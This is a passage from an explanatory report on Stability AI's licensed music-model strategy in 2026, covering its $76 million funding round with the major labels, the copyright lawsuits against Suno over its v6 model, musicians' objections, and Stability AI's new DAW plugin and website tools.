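When Stability AI released Stable Audio 3.0 in May 2026, it said it was already using the new architecture to build "fully licensed audio models for professionals". An architecture is a model's design, separate from its weights and training data, so Stability AI could reuse the designs of SAME and the diffusion transformer but train them on different recordings, including a record company's if it obtained permission. In the May statement, Stability AI didn't identify the recordings for these models or give a release date.

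On 25 August 2026, Stability AI announced $76 million in new capital from a Series B funding round. The new investors were Universal, Sony, Warner, the games publisher Electronic Arts, AMD Ventures and Pacific Alliance Ventures. The investment firms Coatue, Greycroft and Kadmos Capital also took part, as did Sean Parker and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Stability AI had now raised $232 million under Akkaraju, including convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

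According to Music Week's *Stability AI secures $76m in new funding with all three majors*, Stability AI is believed to be the first AI company in which all three major record companies invested directly in the same round. Stability AI disclosed neither its valuation nor how much each company invested, so the size of their stakes is unknown. None of the five board members it named was from a record company. Stability AI listed Universal, Warner and Electronic Arts as existing strategic partners, but not Sony.

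The record companies' shares give them a financial interest in Stability AI's success, but don't give Stability AI permission to train on their recordings. Akkaraju said the investors also bring expertise, credibility and a "direct connection to artists". Stability AI planned to spend the money on creative products, applied research and professional services for customers.

### The fight with Suno

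The three record companies had sued Suno and Udio in 2024, alleging that the startups trained song generators on copyrighted recordings without permission. Suno argued that scraping music was fair use, the position that had led Newton-Rex to resign from Stability AI. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones. Universal and Sony continued their case against Suno, and Sony filed a second lawsuit against Udio over more than 30,000 recordings.

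Suno also lost a case in Germany. On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled that it had to pay licence fees for the repertoire of GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal* describes the ruling as the first by a European court on AI training that took place in the United States.

Suno released its replacement models, v6, in September 2026 and retired its older models at the same time. It had trained v6 on music from Warner and other partners, including BMG, the fourth-largest music company, and Believe, which distributes music for independent artists. It also used data from its users and what its chief product officer, Jack Brody, called accumulated "learnings". VICE's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (2026) notes that neither Suno nor Warner disclosed how many songs Warner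 had supplied.

Universal and Sony filed a new lawsuit against Suno on 18 September. They had found millions of copyrighted songs in Suno's training data, but a judge had not let them add those works to the existing case (Muyskens, 2026, *Universal, Sony Expand IP Battle With AI Music Startup*). A hack in July had already revealed that Suno scraped songs and lyrics from sites including YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius.

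The new case also challenges v6. Universal and Sony argue that Suno's user data consists largely of tracks made by the old models and users' reactions to them, and that this material exists only because Suno copied the labels' recordings. The complaint, quoted in MusicRadar's *Suno's v6 is not a fresh start*, calls v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". If a court accepts this argument, a company that trained on unlicensed music would have to both license new recordings and discard what it learned from users of the old model to make its next model lawful.

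The complaint covers at least 60,202 recordings. Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* puts the maximum damages at $9 billion, or roughly $150,000 a recording, plus up to $2,500 for each time Suno bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno replied that the claims are "fundamentally flawed on both the facts and the law".

### What a documented source is worth

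A business that builds a product on a music generator needs the generator to stay available. The maximum damages in the new case exceed Suno's $5.4 billion valuation, although Universal and Sony would collect that much only if they won on every recording and received the highest award. A smaller loss could still force Suno to withdraw v6 or retrain it. The same risk affects indemnification, which protects a customer only if the company offering it can pay.

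Stability AI's papers list only AudioSparx, Freesound and the Free Music Archive as sources of training audio for its Stable Audio generators, going back to the first version in 2023. The argument against v6 so far has no obvious equivalent for Stable Audio 3.0. This history became more valuable in September 2026, when Suno could also advertise licensed training data and buyers had a new reason to ask what Suno's earlier models were trained on.

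The protection is incomplete, given the musician's lawsuit against Stability AI and AudioSparx. Stability AI also faces other copyright cases over its image models.

The market has so far rewarded popularity much more than documentation. Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026, according to Mediasat's *Suno Unveils Music AI Models With Licensed Partners* (2026). That was over five times as much as Stability AI's Series B, and Suno had not yet released any model trained on licensed music. It has more than two million paying subscribers. Warner's settlement also shows that a startup can use recordings first and negotiate later, which weakens the commercial case for licensing from the start.

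Stability AI accepts part of this. In the May announcement, it wrote that responsibly trained models "are not enough on their own" and that licensed platforms must offer a better experience than unlicensed ones to succeed. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI* mistakenly places this argument in the August press release. The argument is plausible because most listeners can't hear whether a developer licensed its training data. But Stable Audio 3.0 will have difficulty meeting this standard because it can't generate singing, while the most popular rival makes complete songs.

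### Why the labels signed, and why musicians object

The record companies present these deals as a way to protect artists and earn money from a technology they can't stop. Kyncl told Warner's staff that licensing was the company's "most effective lever" for protecting artists and songwriters, though he still considered lawsuits and legislation important. He also said Suno's subscriptions would bring Warner's artists a new kind of income, earned when people make music rather than when they stream it. Jane Davidson, a copyright lawyer interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, thinks the labels settled because they expect to make more from licensing than from winning in court.

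Musicians' organisations object first to the lack of consent. A record company usually owns the recording and can license it under the artist's contract, so the artist may have little say. BMG says Suno will receive music only from artists who choose to take part, and that these artists will be paid for past training as well as future use. Warner's artists can choose whether Suno's users may generate music with their names, voices and compositions. But the Los Angeles Times reports that it isn't always clear whether artists who decline such features also keep their recordings out of training.

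The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026, alleging that they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the session musicians who played on them. The union's president, Tino Gagliardi, says the companies did this "without consent, credit, or compensation". The union relies on a clause in its labour agreement that requires payment when a record company puts a recording to a new use.

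Universal and Warner have asked the court to dismiss the case. Universal argues that it can't owe a payment when the two sides have never agreed on terms for AI, and the union's lawyer conceded that no such agreement exists. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the companies owe money under the clause before anyone has set a rate.

Damon Krukowski, legislative director of United Musicians and Allied Workers, is more worried about displacement. He fears the tools could "destroy the labor market" and leave the industry without artists who can push back. Michelle Lewis, who heads Songwriters of North America, doubts that creators want the technology, since they enjoy the work it would replace. She adds that songwriters find it harder to prove infringement than owners of recordings do, because a copied voice is easier to recognise than a borrowed composition. Brody disputes Krukowski's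 view and says Suno is building ways for independent artists to benefit.

These criticisms apply only partly to Stability AI. The union's lawsuit doesn't concern Stability AI's alliances, and a record company that hasn't licensed its recordings to Stability AI owes session musicians nothing for the use of those recordings. If the professional models use a label's catalogue, the same questions about consent and pay will arise. Losing work to the models is already a concern, whatever the training data. Stable Audio 3.0 makes instrumental tracks and sound effects, so it competes most directly with session players, library composers and sound designers.

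### The musicians' tools and Akkaraju's forecast

In May, Stability AI opened a waiting list for a set of products for musicians. In August 2026, it released early test versions of two of them, which it described in *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio*. One is a plugin for a digital audio workstation (DAW), the software musicians use to record and arrange music. The plugin generates audio directly on a track, matches the project's tempo and saves several takes for comparison. According to Stability AI's *Stable Audio DAW Plugin Guide*, Small SFX and Medium run on the user's computer, while Large runs online and uses credits from the user's account. At launch, the plugin worked only on Macs.

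The other product is a new version of the Stable Audio website, where users can mix several tracks, add effects and extend a piece. They can also ask for changes in their own words, such as less bass or a later build. The models don't accept editing instructions, so the website must have its own way of carrying them out, which Stability AI doesn't explain.

Both tools use Stable Audio 3.0, not the professional models the company said it was building. Stability AI also doesn't mention Universal or Warner in its announcement of them, so the tools may not be what the 2025 alliances were meant to produce.

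Akkaraju made a much larger prediction at a conference on 29 September 2026: within a year, Stability AI's tools would be essential to making all music, according to the headline of *Stability AI CEO* (Cheng, 2026). He also called it "incomprehensible" to build tools for creators without involving them. Working with musicians may well improve the tools, but for the forecast to come true, even musicians who don't want generative AI would have to find them indispensable by September 2027.
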